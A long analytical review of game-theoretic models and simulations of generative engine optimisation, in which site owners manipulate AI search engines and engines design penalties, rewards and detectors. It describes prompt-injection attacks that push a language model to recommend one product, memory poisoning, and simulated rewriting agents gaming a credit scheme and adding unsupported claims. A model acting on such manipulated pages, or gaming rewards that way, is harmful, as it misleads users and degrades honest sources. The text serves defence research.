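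The threat of retaliation deters less if mutual attack destroys nearly the whole market, because a seller who retaliates then spends resources on an attack and gains almost nothing. The refusals by Claude 3 Opus may be an example, if the fourth attacker really did lose 99 percentage points. Hu recommends making mutual attack more damaging to the attackers, but an engine that makes it too damaging could leave the victim of an attack with no reason to retaliate.

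Hu also considers tit-for-tat, in which a seller copies the other's previous move. If a seller attacks once, accepts one round of retaliation and then refrains, the condition for restraint becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p

With c = 0.05, the threshold is 0.88 at p = 0.8, 0.80 at p = 0.5 and 0.50 at p = 0.2. The market damage β does not affect it, because the two sellers never attack in the same round. These thresholds are higher than under permanent retaliation, but they fall steadily as attacks get weaker, so with a fixed cost a partial defence no longer has a perverse effect.

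Tit-for-tat has a credibility problem. If both sellers follow it after one attack, they take turns attacking forever. A seller patient enough to refrain would do better to overlook the attack, since the other seller would then go back to refraining. A rival who anticipates this has less reason to refrain.

The model is too pessimistic because it assumes that one successful attack wins the whole market. Buyers don't treat a Nikon and an unknown camera as interchangeable, and answers often recommend several products. If a successful attack won only three quarters of the market, the threshold under permanent retaliation at p = 0.5 would fall from 0.62 to 0.38.

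The engine doesn't adapt in Hu's model either, and affects the game only through fixed values of p, c and β. In reality, an engine may fix the weakness that an attack exploits, which would stop the victim from retaliating with the same attack. Suppose δ is 0.98 but the attack has only a 50% chance of still working in the next round. Since the fix returns both sellers to equal shares, the attacker should discount later losses as if δ were 0.49. At p = 0.5 this is below the threshold, so a seller does better by attacking first.

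Fast fixes limit how long an attack does damage, but they also encourage owners to exploit a new weakness before it disappears. Xu and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed engine and model a repeated game with partial monitoring in which the platform also acts. In their simulations, attackers adapted to conventional defences with rewrites that made pages worse and added unsupported claims.

### Unequal and numerous sellers

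Hu extends the model to sellers who differ in their success rates, costs or patience (discount factors). Restraint then depends on the seller with the strongest reason to attack. If the sellers differ in only one respect, that is the seller with the higher success rate, the lower cost or the lower discount factor. If one seller's attacks succeed more often but cost more, which seller has the stronger reason to attack depends on the parameter values.

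Suppose seller 1's attacks succeed with probability p₁ and seller 2's with the higher probability p₂. Under permanent retaliation, seller 2 refrains only if

δ₂ ≥ (p₂ − 2c) / (p₁ + (1 − β)p₁p₂)

Let p₁ be 0.4 and p₂ be 0.8, with c and β as before. Seller 1's threshold is 0.30, but seller 2's is 1.18. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so no amount of patience would make seller 2 refrain. If both attack instead of refraining, seller 1's payoff per round falls from 0.50 to 0.15, but seller 2's rises from 0.50 to 0.55, so seller 2 isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

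Hu concludes that in such cases restraint depends on the stronger seller valuing future payoffs highly enough. The example shows that this can fail when attackers are unequal enough. Hu's other proposals, profit-sharing and penalties aimed at particular sellers, fit the case better because they change the payoffs.

The model also gives each seller half of the market when neither attacks. A newcomer that the engine never recommends gains nothing by refraining, so a rival has nothing to threaten to take away. This may explain better than impatience does why little-known brands pay for promotional articles.

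Hu reports that in markets with many sellers, once the number of attackers is large, restraint becomes easier as that number grows because attackers have to share the gains. This result applies to a group that starts attacking together. A seller who attacked first, while everyone else refrained, would not have to share the gains.

To find the threshold for this lone attacker, one needs the payoff when all N sellers later attack. Hu's formula for that payoff leaves out the chance that a particular seller is among the winners, and with two sellers it doesn't reduce to the Q of the basic model. The direct extension of the basic model is

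Q = (1 − (1 − β)pᴺ) / N − c

With p = 0.5 and the same cost and β, the lone attacker's threshold rises from 0.62 with two sellers to 0.85 with four and 0.89 with eight. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows, although Hu's result might suggest the opposite.

The first attacker among eight sellers can win the whole market, whereas restraint gives each seller only an eighth. The later punishment is also milder, because the formula reduces the market's value only if all eight attacks succeed, which happens 0.4% of the time. Nestaas and colleagues found losses with fewer than eight attackers, so the formula probably understates the damage in a crowded market. But sellers in such a market find it harder to identify the attacker, and they can't easily retaliate against that seller alone. An injection that tells the language model to recommend only one camera takes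 recommendations from all the others, including those whose makers have never attacked.

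## The ranker as a player: penalties, rewards and who moves first

In most of the games so far, site owners respond to one another while the engine's ranking rule stays the same. Real engines also change their rules in response to what owners do. Whether pages improve as a result depends on what the engine penalises and rewards, and partly on which side has to commit first.

### Why the order of moves matters

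In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a choice, and the other (the follower) responds after seeing it. The leader therefore has to work out how the follower would respond to each option.

Suppose an engine can penalise pages that look manipulated or do nothing, and the owner of a tablet shop can manipulate the shop's page or leave it alone. The penalty sometimes hits honest pages, which hurts the shop and makes the engine's answers worse. Each cell lists the engine's payoff first.

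| | Shop leaves page alone | Shop manipulates page |
|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Penalty** | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the engine leads, it adopts the penalty because the shop then leaves its page alone and the engine gets 3. Without the penalty, the shop would manipulate its page and the engine would get 1. If the shop leads, it leaves its page alone because the engine would respond to manipulation with the penalty. The engine then has no reason to adopt the penalty, and the payoffs are 4 and 2. If neither side commits, no pair of choices is stable. The shop manipulates its page, the engine adopts the penalty, the shop restores its page, the engine drops the penalty, and the cycle repeats.

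Both sides do best here when the shop moves first, but only if the engine responds so fast that the shop earns almost nothing from manipulation in the meantime.

Research on strategic classification, in which people change their data to get a better decision from an algorithm, usually has the decision-maker move first. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant may then change the data at some cost. Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision is correct for the original data. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the change, so a change is worthwhile only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. By contrast, the attacker in the worst-case guarantees ignores cost.

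Their main example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their home, which predicts success at school until parents start buying books to get their children in. Suppose the children who would do well come from homes with more than 100 books, and a family will buy at most 19 more to get a child admitted. If the school sets the bar at 101 books, every family with at least 82 will reach it. If the school anticipates this and sets the bar at 120, only families with more than 100 books will reach it, so the school admits only the children who would do well, and all of them. But families with 101 to 119 books now have to buy books they don't need. A search engine that raises its standards to allow for GEO could similarly force honest site owners to optimise their pages just to keep their place.

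According to Hardt and colleagues, hiding the rule isn't a reliable alternative because outsiders can often infer it from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that a decision-maker who hides the rule no longer knows what people believe it to be, and so can't predict their response. Most methods assume that people respond to the real rule, an assumption that can be misleading when people have only a rough idea of it.

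The decision-maker can lead or follow. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the side that updates much faster ends up as the follower. A spam filter's operator leads if the filter stays in place for months, because spammers have time to adapt to it. If the operator retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they need emails that will do well against the retrained filter.

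Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides can prefer that the people being scored move first. In one of their models, people can shift their data by up to 2 units to get a higher predicted score, and the true effect of the data has size 1. They shift it by the full 2 when the decision-maker moves first, but by only 1 when they move first themselves, because a bigger shift would make the retrained model give the data much less weight. Letting them move first reduces the prediction error due to manipulation from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises their average gain in score from 0.40 to 0.50. The proof requires the two sides to adapt at very different speeds, so an engine that takes weeks to notice a new GEO method couldn't count on this result.

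### Gaming and real improvement

Some changes improve the thing being judged, although Hardt and colleagues treat every change as gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can encourage such improvements. One of their examples is a restaurant on a review site that ranks by ratings and number of visits. The owner could pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food would improve both measures.

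Suppose an engine scores tablet review sites on how many test results they publish and how often other sites mention them. A day of real testing raises each score by 2. A day spent inventing results raises the test score by 3, and a day spent buying mentions raises the mention score by 3. If the engine uses only one score, a site gains 3 points a day by faking that score and 2 by testing. If the engine adds the two scores, testing gains 4 points a day and cheating still gains 3, so the site does real tests.

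One can check whether any rule can work by dividing what a day of testing adds to each score by what a day of cheating adds, then summing the results. If the sum is at least 1, some weighting of the scores makes testing the best choice. Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so such a weighting exists. If a day of testing raised each score by only 1, the sum would be 2/3 and no rule that rewards higher scores could work. Three days of testing would then add 3 to each score, but a site could get the same result with a day of inventing and a day of buying, and have a day left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can produce a desired mix of effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

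Repeated decisions make real improvement easier to encourage, because one improvement can help in several rounds. In a one-off decision, nobody improves if gaming brings the same gain at a lower cost. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that over many rounds the cost of improvement, c⁺, effectively falls to (1 − βγ)c⁺, where β is how much people value the future and γ is how much of an improvement lasts, both below 1. If improvement costs 3, gaming costs 2 and βγ is 0.5, the effective cost of improvement is 1.5, so a well-designed rule might encourage it.

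Sharp cut-offs can encourage manipulation instead of improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that people close to the threshold choose manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, over improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work. An engine that cites only three pages has such a cut-off, so the owner of the fourth-ranked page may be the most tempted to manipulate.

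### Counting the harm to honest pages

A defence that stops manipulation by ignoring most pages is useless, so its objective should include harm to honest pages. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, does this for AI agents that store memories, where an attacker tries to plant a false one. The defender leads by committing to a detection rule, and chooses it to minimise

attack success + λ · false-positive rate

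where λ is the weight on false alarms. Suppose a filter cuts attack success from 50% to 10% but flags 30% of honest memories. With λ = 1, it scores 0.4, which is better than the 0.5 without a filter. With λ = 2, it scores 0.7, and the defender should leave it off.

Gowda's detector flags memories that are unusually similar to past queries, because a planted memory has to resemble a query to be retrieved. A search engine couldn't rely on this signal, since honest site owners also write pages to match what people ask.

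Li and colleagues measure how much an answer still draws on honest pages during an attack, compared with an answer written without one. With GPT-5.5, an instruction to scrutinise possibly manipulated sources cut attack success from 45% to 36%, but it made the model warier of sources in general, and the use of honest pages fell from 90% to 72%. Their trained reranker, used on its own, cut attack success to 10% and raised the use of honest pages to 99%. These figures don't cover honest owners who use GEO methods, since the test counts every rewritten page as an attack.

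### How strong a penalty should be

Xu and colleagues model a repeated game between site owners and an engine that accounts for the interests of both sides. In each round, the owners see the engine's last defence and rewrite their pages. The engine then compares the old and new versions, infers the owners' strategy and updates its defence. Because the engine never observes the strategy directly, they call this a game of partial monitoring.

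The owners therefore move first in each round, but a true Stackelberg leader would also anticipate the engine's next defence. Xu and colleagues instead analyse an outcome in which each side's choice is the best response to the other's, as in a Nash equilibrium.

Each page i has a quality qᵢ and a level of manipulation mᵢ. The engine gives it the score

vᵢ = β · qᵢ − α · mᵢ + bᵢ

where β is the weight on quality, α is the strength of the penalty and bᵢ covers everything else. Under the softmax rule, the probability of a citation is then proportional to e^(vᵢ).

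An owner's payoff is the page's exposure in the answer minus the cost of rewriting, which includes the risk of detection. The engine's payoff falls with the exposure of the rewritten pages, with the harm that the penalty does to good pages, and with the square of the penalty. For small penalties, the best choice is

α\* = (B − μβρσ_qσ_m) / (Q + γ)

or zero if this is negative. B is the rate at which a small penalty cuts the rewritten pages' exposure, and Q adjusts for how this effect changes as the penalty grows. μ is the weight on harm to good pages, and γ is the weight on the squared penalty. σ_q and σ_m measure how much quality and manipulation vary between pages, and ρ is the correlation between them.

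Suppose B is 0.6, μβσ_qσ_m is 1 and Q + γ is 2. If quality and manipulation are uncorrelated, the best penalty is 0.30. It falls to 0.15 at a correlation of 0.3, and to zero at 0.6 or above. This fits the earlier point that good and manipulated pages share many features, so a penalty affects both. However, the formula holds B fixed, and in practice B would also change as the correlation rose.

More strangely, manipulation never helps in this model. It lowers a page's score when there is a penalty and has no effect when there isn't, so a rational owner would have no reason to do it. The next example gives owners a reason to manipulate.

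### Three pages under three rules

Suppose three sites review the same tablet. Each unit of manipulation adds 1 to a page's score, counted here as part of b, and the weight on quality is 1. Pages A and C have a quality of 2, and B has a quality of 1. A is written plainly. B has 2 units of manipulation, such as a falsely authoritative tone. C has 1 unit, but its owner has also moved the battery life, a fact readers can check, from the bottom of the page to the top.

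| Chance of the citation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| **Penalty of 2 per unit of manipulation** | 71% | 4% | 26% |
| **Same penalty, plus a credit of 1 per checkable fact** | 49% | 2% | 49% |

Without a penalty, the worst page does as well as C and much better than A. The penalty corrects this but overshoots, leaving C far behind A although they are equally good. The credit brings them level. A penalty of exactly 1 would also bring them level by cancelling the boost from manipulation, but an engine can't measure that boost precisely.

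The credit also changes what B's owner should do. Under the penalty alone, removing the manipulation raises B's chance from 4% to 21%, and after that only better content can help. With the credit, removing the manipulation raises B's chance to 16%, and moving one checkable fact to the top raises it to 33%. The credit encourages restraint by increasing the reward for honest edits, rather than by making attacks more expensive, as the engine could in Hu's model.

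### Rewarding verifiable facts

Xu and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind called "verifiable-content rewards" (VCR). A language model compares the old and new versions of a page and counts the facts in the new version that the old version supports and that are now easier to find. In their example, a seller of earphones gives more prominence to the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud, which count as three facts. Phrases such as "industry-leading" don't count. The page earns a fixed credit per fact, up to a cap.

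The engine also uses the old and new versions to work out how owners are trying to manipulate it. Language models describe the differences, turn them into general rules, merge the duplicates and discard rules that would fit any good page. A page's suspicion score is how strongly it matches these rules (from 0 to 1) multiplied by how much it has recently changed.

The engine then subtracts the credit from the suspicion score and puts the pages with the lowest results first in the model's input. If a page matches the rules at 0.8 and the size of its change is 0.5, its suspicion score is 0.40. Subtracting credit for three facts at 0.1 each leaves 0.10. The engine also warns the model about suspicious patterns and labels each page, but it removes nothing. It compares versions before anyone asks a question, so the comparison doesn't delay the answer.

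Xu and colleagues prove that a small credit for checkable content helps users and leaves owners about as well off as before. Suppose each unit of this content is worth 0.5 to users, and a credit of strength 0.1 leads an owner to add 0.2 units. Users then gain 0.1, and the owner gains 0.01 after paying for the edit. The proof assumes that checkable content is unrelated to manipulation, which was roughly true in their data (correlation between −0.05 and 0.1).

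The result covers only small changes around a starting point, and the main experiments set the reward strength at 1. It also treats a higher score as the owner's payoff, although citations depend on how a page scores relative to others. If all three tablet sites earned the same credit, their shares would stay the same, but each would still have paid for the edit.

Their argument that penalties alone lead to a dead end, where further edits and penalties no longer help users, is weaker. The proof assumes that owners have already run out of worthwhile improvements and that the harm from false claims cancels out the benefit of better formatting. These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, so the case for the dead end rests on the simulations.

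### Five simulated rounds

In the simulations, AutoGEO, an automatic rewriting tool, played the site owner for five rounds. Xu and colleagues used three sets of up to 1,000 questions (shopping, general and research), with five candidate pages per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 took turns as the engine.

They compared VCR with three other defences. One warned the model about suspicious pages and moved them down the input, another removed such pages, and the third deleted 24 typical GEO phrases. The defence score is the percentage by which a defence reduced the rewritten pages' exposure. The creator score is the percentage by which those pages' exposure under the defence differed from their exposure before rewriting. The table shows the results for shopping questions with Gemini, with exposure before rewriting set at 100. The exposure figures are calculated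 from the published scores.

| Defence | Exposure after rewriting, without the defence | Exposure after rewriting, with the defence | Defence score | Creator score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 101 | 98 | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Removal | 99 | 49 | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Deleting phrases | 99 | 100 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| VCR | 119 | 102 | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

Removal improved defence by almost exactly as much as it hurt creators. VCR had the highest sum in all nine combinations of engine and question set, and led the best alternative by 12.1 points on average. Its lead ranged from 2.2 points on research questions with GPT-4o-mini to 24.1 on shopping questions with Claude. On shopping questions, VCR also kept a positive sum against four other GEO methods.

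The credit and the penalty were both necessary. Without the penalty, the rewriting tool collected credits unchecked and the sum turned negative. Removing the credit left the sum near zero. Giving the model the same information about checkable facts as text, without reordering the pages, didn't help either.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the change in rewriting with a page comparing the video games ARK and Roblox. By the fifth round, the page had four to six unsupported claims under the warning, including "over 100 unique dinosaurs", compared with one under VCR.

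In another test, the researchers told the simulated owner exactly how the reward worked. VCR's sum fell but stayed far above the warning's in every round. Xu and colleagues argue that the most effective way to game the rule is to add checkable content, which the rule is meant to encourage. This result is encouraging because real owners would probably learn the rule eventually, but five rounds with an automatic tool are a mild test. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that owners could repeat a fact or split it into several to earn more credit, and that the cap only limits how much they gain.

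### What the combined score measures

The sum of the two scores is a poor measure of a defence. Let g₀ be the exposure of the target pages before rewriting, gₐ their exposure after rewriting without a defence, and g_d their exposure after rewriting with one. The sum is then

(gₐ − g_d)/gₐ + (g_d − g₀)/g₀ = (g_d/gₐ) · (gₐ − g₀)/g₀

For a given set of rewritten pages that have gained exposure, this sum is larger when the defence leaves more of that exposure in place. For the pages written under VCR in the table, switching off the defence would have raised the sum from 16.6 to 19.4.

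VCR leads because the pages rewritten under it would have gained 19% in exposure without a defence, while those rewritten under the other defences would have gained almost nothing. The extra exposure may reflect better pages, as Xu and colleagues believe, but more effective manipulation would also raise the sum.

The result for removal follows from the same formula. When rewriting hardly changes exposure, gₐ is close to g₀ and the sum is close to zero for any defence, because whatever counts as defence also counts as a loss to creators. In the shopping test, rewriting had not raised the pages' exposure, so there was no gain for the engine to undo. Removing pages still scored 50 points for defence, all from exposure the pages had before rewriting.

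Equal weights also favour VCR. As Dekel and colleagues found for attribution rules, the best choice depends on whose welfare gets more weight. In Xu and colleagues' tests with Gemini, removal becomes the best defence once the engine's side has more than about 60% of the weight on shopping questions, 57% on general questions and 53% on research questions. They call such priorities short-sighted because creators who lose traffic may stop producing content. However, their simulations don't model that effect, and 53% is close to equal weighting.

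The creator score counts any loss of exposure as harm, even when a page had more exposure than it deserved. It also covers only the pages that the tool rewrites, so it leaves out gains by other creators. When an engine cites one tablet shop less, for example, it usually cites another more. Xu and colleagues call the outcome a "win-win" because creators' exposure stayed within 5 points of its original level in all nine combinations, although it fell slightly in eight of them.

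The direct quality ratings avoid these problems. On shopping questions, a language model rated the factual accuracy of pages rewritten under VCR at 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.78 to 0.79 under the other defences. The average rating of the answers was 0.520, compared with 0.506 to 0.515. This supports the claim that the credit improves pages, but the benefit to users looks very small.

### The need for an earlier version

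VCR can only check a new version of a page against the old one, so it rewards owners for presenting existing information better but not for finding out anything new. If a review site measures a tablet's battery life and adds the result, the site earns no credit because the old version doesn't contain the figure. VCR may even count the figure as an unsupported claim.

The old version may also be wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a false statement already on the page can earn credit, so an owner could publish an invented battery life, wait, and then move it to the top of the page.

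The researchers considered using other websites to confirm new facts, and tested what would happen if the attacker wrote the supporting page. Checking against the forged page missed a substantial share of invented claims, although it also removed nearly all the credit. They conclude that the old version is safer to check against because the attacker doesn't control it. That is true in the simulation, where the first version comes from a dataset, but a real site owner usually wrote the old version too.

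New pages are a bigger gap in the scheme. The published algorithm sets the amount of change to zero for a page with no earlier version, which makes its suspicion score zero too, even though Xu and colleagues say the scheme relies on that score alone for such pages. In the earlier example, an honest page with a result of 0.10 would rank behind a manipulated page that had just appeared at a new address. The Chinese network that Tang and colleagues mapped works by publishing new articles, so the scheme would barely affect it. Xu and colleagues defend their focus on existing pages by citing research that about 40% of pages change within a week and only 8% are new, but those figures come from studies in 2003 and 2004.

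A detector that needs only the current page would also work on new pages. The reranker of Li and colleagues works this way once trained. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such detectors separate optimised pages from honest ones, using 3,200 texts that included honest ones written by people and by AI. The existing detector with the best overall results, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, wrongly flagged 63% of the honest AI-written texts and 7% of the honest human-written ones, apparently because it had learned to recognise AI writing as much as GEO.

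Chu and colleagues then trained a detector on pairs of texts so that its score would rise when a GEO method rewrote a text, but stay the same when an AI only corrected grammar and phrasing. This cut false-positive rates to about 12% for AI-written texts and 1% for human-written ones. An engine that demoted flagged pages would still mostly hurt honest owners who write with AI. Martinez similarly warns that strict filters may penalise small publishers who legitimately describe their own products, while lax ones favour anyone who can publish in bulk.

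The new detector flagged 8.9% of 10,095 pages that Google Search and a Gemini-based search had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. GEO may well be spreading, but a growing number of AI-written pages that don't use GEO could explain part of the rise, because the detector wrongly flags AI-written texts more often than human-written ones.

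## What simulations and benchmarks show when many site owners optimise

If GEO keeps spreading, most owners who rewrite a page will compete with others who have done the same. In most experiments, researchers still edit only one page. Martinez argues that such tests can't predict an equilibrium, because an edit to one page also changes how visible the others are. He recommends editing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pages in turn, and also measuring what happens to the unedited pages. A few studies now let many pages change at once, so we can compare their results with the formal models.

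### Gains that shrink as rivals adopt

Puerto and colleagues built their benchmark from about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents in six domains: Amazon products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the pages, and either GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku served as the engine. A page's gain is its citation rank before the rewrite minus its rank afterwards, so a page that moves from fourth to second gains 2.

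Most of the methods were styles from the original GEO paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, such as an authoritative tone or added quotations. Puerto and colleagues added a method that combines these styles and another that puts a summary for the language model at the top of the page. With a single adopter, they found a significant gain in only three of the 54 combinations of method and domain they count when GPT-4o-mini was the engine, and in none when Haiku was.

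The summary did best, moving retail pages up by 0.36 places on average, but 61% of the pages didn't move and 13% fell. Adding statistics, one of the better methods in the original GEO paper, moved pages in the debate domain down by 0.80 places. Moving a retail page to the front of the model's input helped far more than any of these methods.

These results rule out large effects more firmly than small ones. The retail test had 500 questions, enough to detect an average gain of about a fifth of a place. The debate test had only 142, and its results varied more. Improving the fluency of debate pages gained 0.32 places, almost as much as the summary did in retail, but this wasn't significant after correcting for the many methods tested.

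Puerto and colleagues then tested the two best methods in retail and video games as the number of adopters rose from one page per question to all ten. The average gain per adopter fell steadily and approached zero at full adoption. They conclude that optimising for conversational search is a zero-sum game, in which one page can rise only if others fall.

Part of this result is arithmetic. The average place of ten pages in ten places is always 5.5, so the average gain must be zero when all ten adopt the method, however good it is. The experiment asked the engine for only the best five of ten products, but the average is still fixed if all the omitted products count as tied. The experiment adds information about how the gain declines as more pages adopt the method.

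### Why shrinking gains are not yet a prisoner's dilemma

An owner deciding whether to rewrite a page needs to compare the place it would get if rewritten now with the place it would get if left unchanged. The average gain instead compares an adopter's place with its place before anyone adopted the method, so it doesn't show that owners will lose interest once everyone uses it.

Suppose a rewritten page always comes before an unedited one, and pages of the same kind share their places at random.

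| Pages rewritten | Average place of rewritten pages | Their average gain | Average place of unedited pages | Gain to the next owner who rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0 | | |

The average gain falls to zero, as in the benchmark, but the incentive to rewrite stays the same. The last owner who hasn't rewritten ranks tenth and would gain as much from rewriting as the first owner to rewrite did.

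When all ten owners have rewritten their pages, each has an average place of 5.5, the same as at the start. Nobody is worse off, so this still isn't a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes one if rewriting has a cost. If that cost is equivalent to losing one place, all ten owners end up one place worse off, yet any owner who went back to the original page would lose another 3.5 places. If the cost exceeds 4.5 places, nobody rewrites and there is no dilemma. If the method gains only 0.36 places, even a small cost would make rewriting not worthwhile.

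All owners can also lose if the engine's answers get worse or recommend fewer products, as in the four-rival test by Nestaas and colleagues. A score based on a fixed set of places can't detect such a loss. Puerto and colleagues say their results complement that test because different methods can lead to different games, which seems right. But their average covers only the adopters, so it doesn't show how much the other owners lost by not adopting.

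*Beyond the Vacuum* also varies how many rivals rewrite their pages. It trains a model to choose a combination of edits after looking at the competing pages, instead of applying one method everywhere. Of the methods it tested, this one lost its advantage most slowly as adoption rose. This may be because the model finds edits that rivals haven't made, though a rival could use the same model.

### Why AutoGEO reports larger gains

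AutoGEO, the rewriting system from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, seems to contradict the benchmark. It learns what an engine favours from the engine's answers. For each training question, it picks the two source pages that differ most in visibility, and a language model explains why one did better. AutoGEO turns these explanations into general rules, merges duplicates and discards doubtful ones. A language model then rewrites pages to follow the rules.

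The tests used five pages per question and rewrote one of them. The table shows the share of the answer's words that appear in sentences citing that page, before and after the rewrite.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20.1% → 42.9% | 19.6% → 35.1% | 20.1% → 30.5% |
| General | 19.3% → 34.4% | 20.7% → 26.5% | 19.4% → 22.3% |
| Shopping | 18.1% → 33.5% | 18.5% → 30.0% | 20.7% → 23.3% |

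Both papers tested GPT-4o-mini, so the engine can't explain the whole difference from Puerto and colleagues' results. The rewriting method explains some of it, because Puerto and colleagues never tested rules learned from a particular engine. On shopping questions with Gemini, the nine older methods raised the share from 18.1% to between 18.5% and 22.5%, much less than the learned rules did. In both papers, then, general advice about style did little for products.

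Much of the rest is probably due to the measure, because a page can take up more of an answer without appearing any earlier in it. One of the learned rules is to cover a topic comprehensively, and a page that covers more aspects of the topic gives the engine more to cite. AutoGEO also reports a position-weighted share, which rose by about as much, but length can still outweigh position in that measure.

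Puerto and colleagues also attribute the gap between their results and those of Aggarwal and colleagues to the measure used. They add that the position-weighted scores in the original GEO paper already implied that the methods don't improve the order of citations. That argument is weak, since some of the methods, such as adding quotations, clearly raised the position-weighted share. Scoring the same rewritten pages on both measures would test this explanation directly, but neither team did this.

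The gains also go to an owner who uses AutoGEO alone. When one page's share of a research answer rises to 42.9%, the other four fall from about 20% each to 14.3%. If all five owners used AutoGEO, their average share would be 20% again. The gains may be fragile even before every owner adopts it. In the five-round simulation by Xu and colleagues, which used the same Gemini model as the engine, AutoGEO's rewrites hardly raised exposure on shopping questions under most defences.

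AutoGEO mostly preserved answer quality, which is why its paper calls the method cooperative, but some scores fell. With Claude, one of the two measures of faithfulness to the sources fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on research questions and from 83.5 to 78.8 on general questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the clarity score fell from 66.1 to 54.5 on shopping questions.

### Competitions among language-model agents

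The studies discussed so far apply a method once and measure the result, whereas in the games owners keep responding to each other. *LEMSS* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with language models as the owners. Four or five agents competed for first place on each of 30 commercial queries, over 30 rounds. After each round, the agents saw the texts and their ranking, but not the ranking function, and then revised their own texts. The agents in the published analysis were small versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2.

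Like the students in earlier ranking competitions, the agents copied winners. Successive winning texts became more alike over the rounds, and the variety within each ranked list shrank further than in a seven-round competition among students. Among five Gemma agents, only about half the texts were still distinct by the end, and the rest were exact copies. Telling Llama agents not to copy preserved more distinct texts, but human graders found the top-ranked texts less relevant and of lower quality in most rounds. Mordo and colleagues suggest this is because copying a winner helps an agent produce a relevant text.

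The agents' winning texts looked less like spam than the students'. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of the three graders considered an agent's text valid and not spam or keyword-stuffed, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for a student's text. The students' texts were slightly more relevant. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports that the quality of the agents' texts tended to decline slightly over the rounds.

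The agents also edited less and less until their texts largely settled. In the publishers' game of Madmon and colleagues, when the closest page always wins, sites can instead cycle forever between outdoing each other and retreating towards their original pages, but only if moving away from the original page carries a high enough penalty. The agents' prompt asked them to stay close to their text, but their score included no penalty for moving away from it. The competitions are therefore consistent with the model, but they don't test the conditions that produce the cycle.

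More surprisingly, the ranking function had little effect on how the agents behaved, although the formal models make it central. Mordo and colleagues compared two functions based on embeddings with one based on matching words, and found that the choice of language model and prompt mattered much more. All three functions put the highest-scoring text first every time, so although they reward different things, they reward a small lead equally sharply. The formal models predict that changing this sharpness would have large effects, but nobody varied it in the competitions.

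The agents in these contests relied on prompts alone. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to win. They simulated competitions on 450 queries, took the top-ranked and bottom-ranked texts from one round of each, and trained the model to write texts like the winner more often and texts like the loser less often. They then entered the trained agent in new competitions against four untrained ones. If all five agents were equally good, each would win 20% of the rounds.

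The best agent, based on a small model from Mistral, won 75% of rounds against untrained copies of itself and 60% against a mix of other models. An agent trained on texts written without any competition was much weaker, winning 29% against the mix. Much of the best agent's skill was therefore in dealing with rivals that adapt, not just in knowing what the ranking function ranks highly. Martinez's objection to tests with a single optimiser applies to training as well. The gain wasn't universal, since a Llama agent trained in the same way as the best agent won 24% against the mix, no more than its best rival.

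By the last round, the untrained agents had caught up somewhat by converging on similar texts, although the trained agent kept a clear lead. When several trained agents competed with each other, their texts became more alike. An owner with a better optimiser therefore gains for a while at the expense of rivals who lack one, but five equally good agents would be back at 20% each.

The winning agent was also less faithful to the original texts than students were. In a separate test in which it revised texts from a student competition once, it scored 0.41 for faithfulness, which reflects the share of sentences that the original text supports, while the students scored 0.79. The untrained version of the model scored even lower, at 0.35, so training didn't cause the problem. Larger untrained models scored between 0.67 and 0.94, which suggests that the agent's low score has more to do with its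 small size than with competition.

### Ranking success and quality

A contest over rank only helps users if the things that raise a page's rank also make it better. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how closely rank and quality stay linked over 20 rounds. They took 20 questions from each of the six domains in the benchmark by Puerto and colleagues, with five to ten pages per question. To stop one model from favouring its own work, they used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rank the pages, GPT-5.4-mini to rewrite them and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge their quality.

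In each round, the ranker orders the pages for each question five times, with the input shuffled, and the simulation averages the results. A statistical model then compares the top tenth of pages with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of headings and similarity to the question, and selects the five that best predict success. Each losing page has about a 29% chance of being rewritten to move it towards the winners' average on those five features. The rewriter must not invent facts.

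The ranker's preferences matter only if they affect what users see. Gao and colleagues checked whether they do by having the ranker also write answers with citations. A cited page ranked above an uncited one about 85% of the time.

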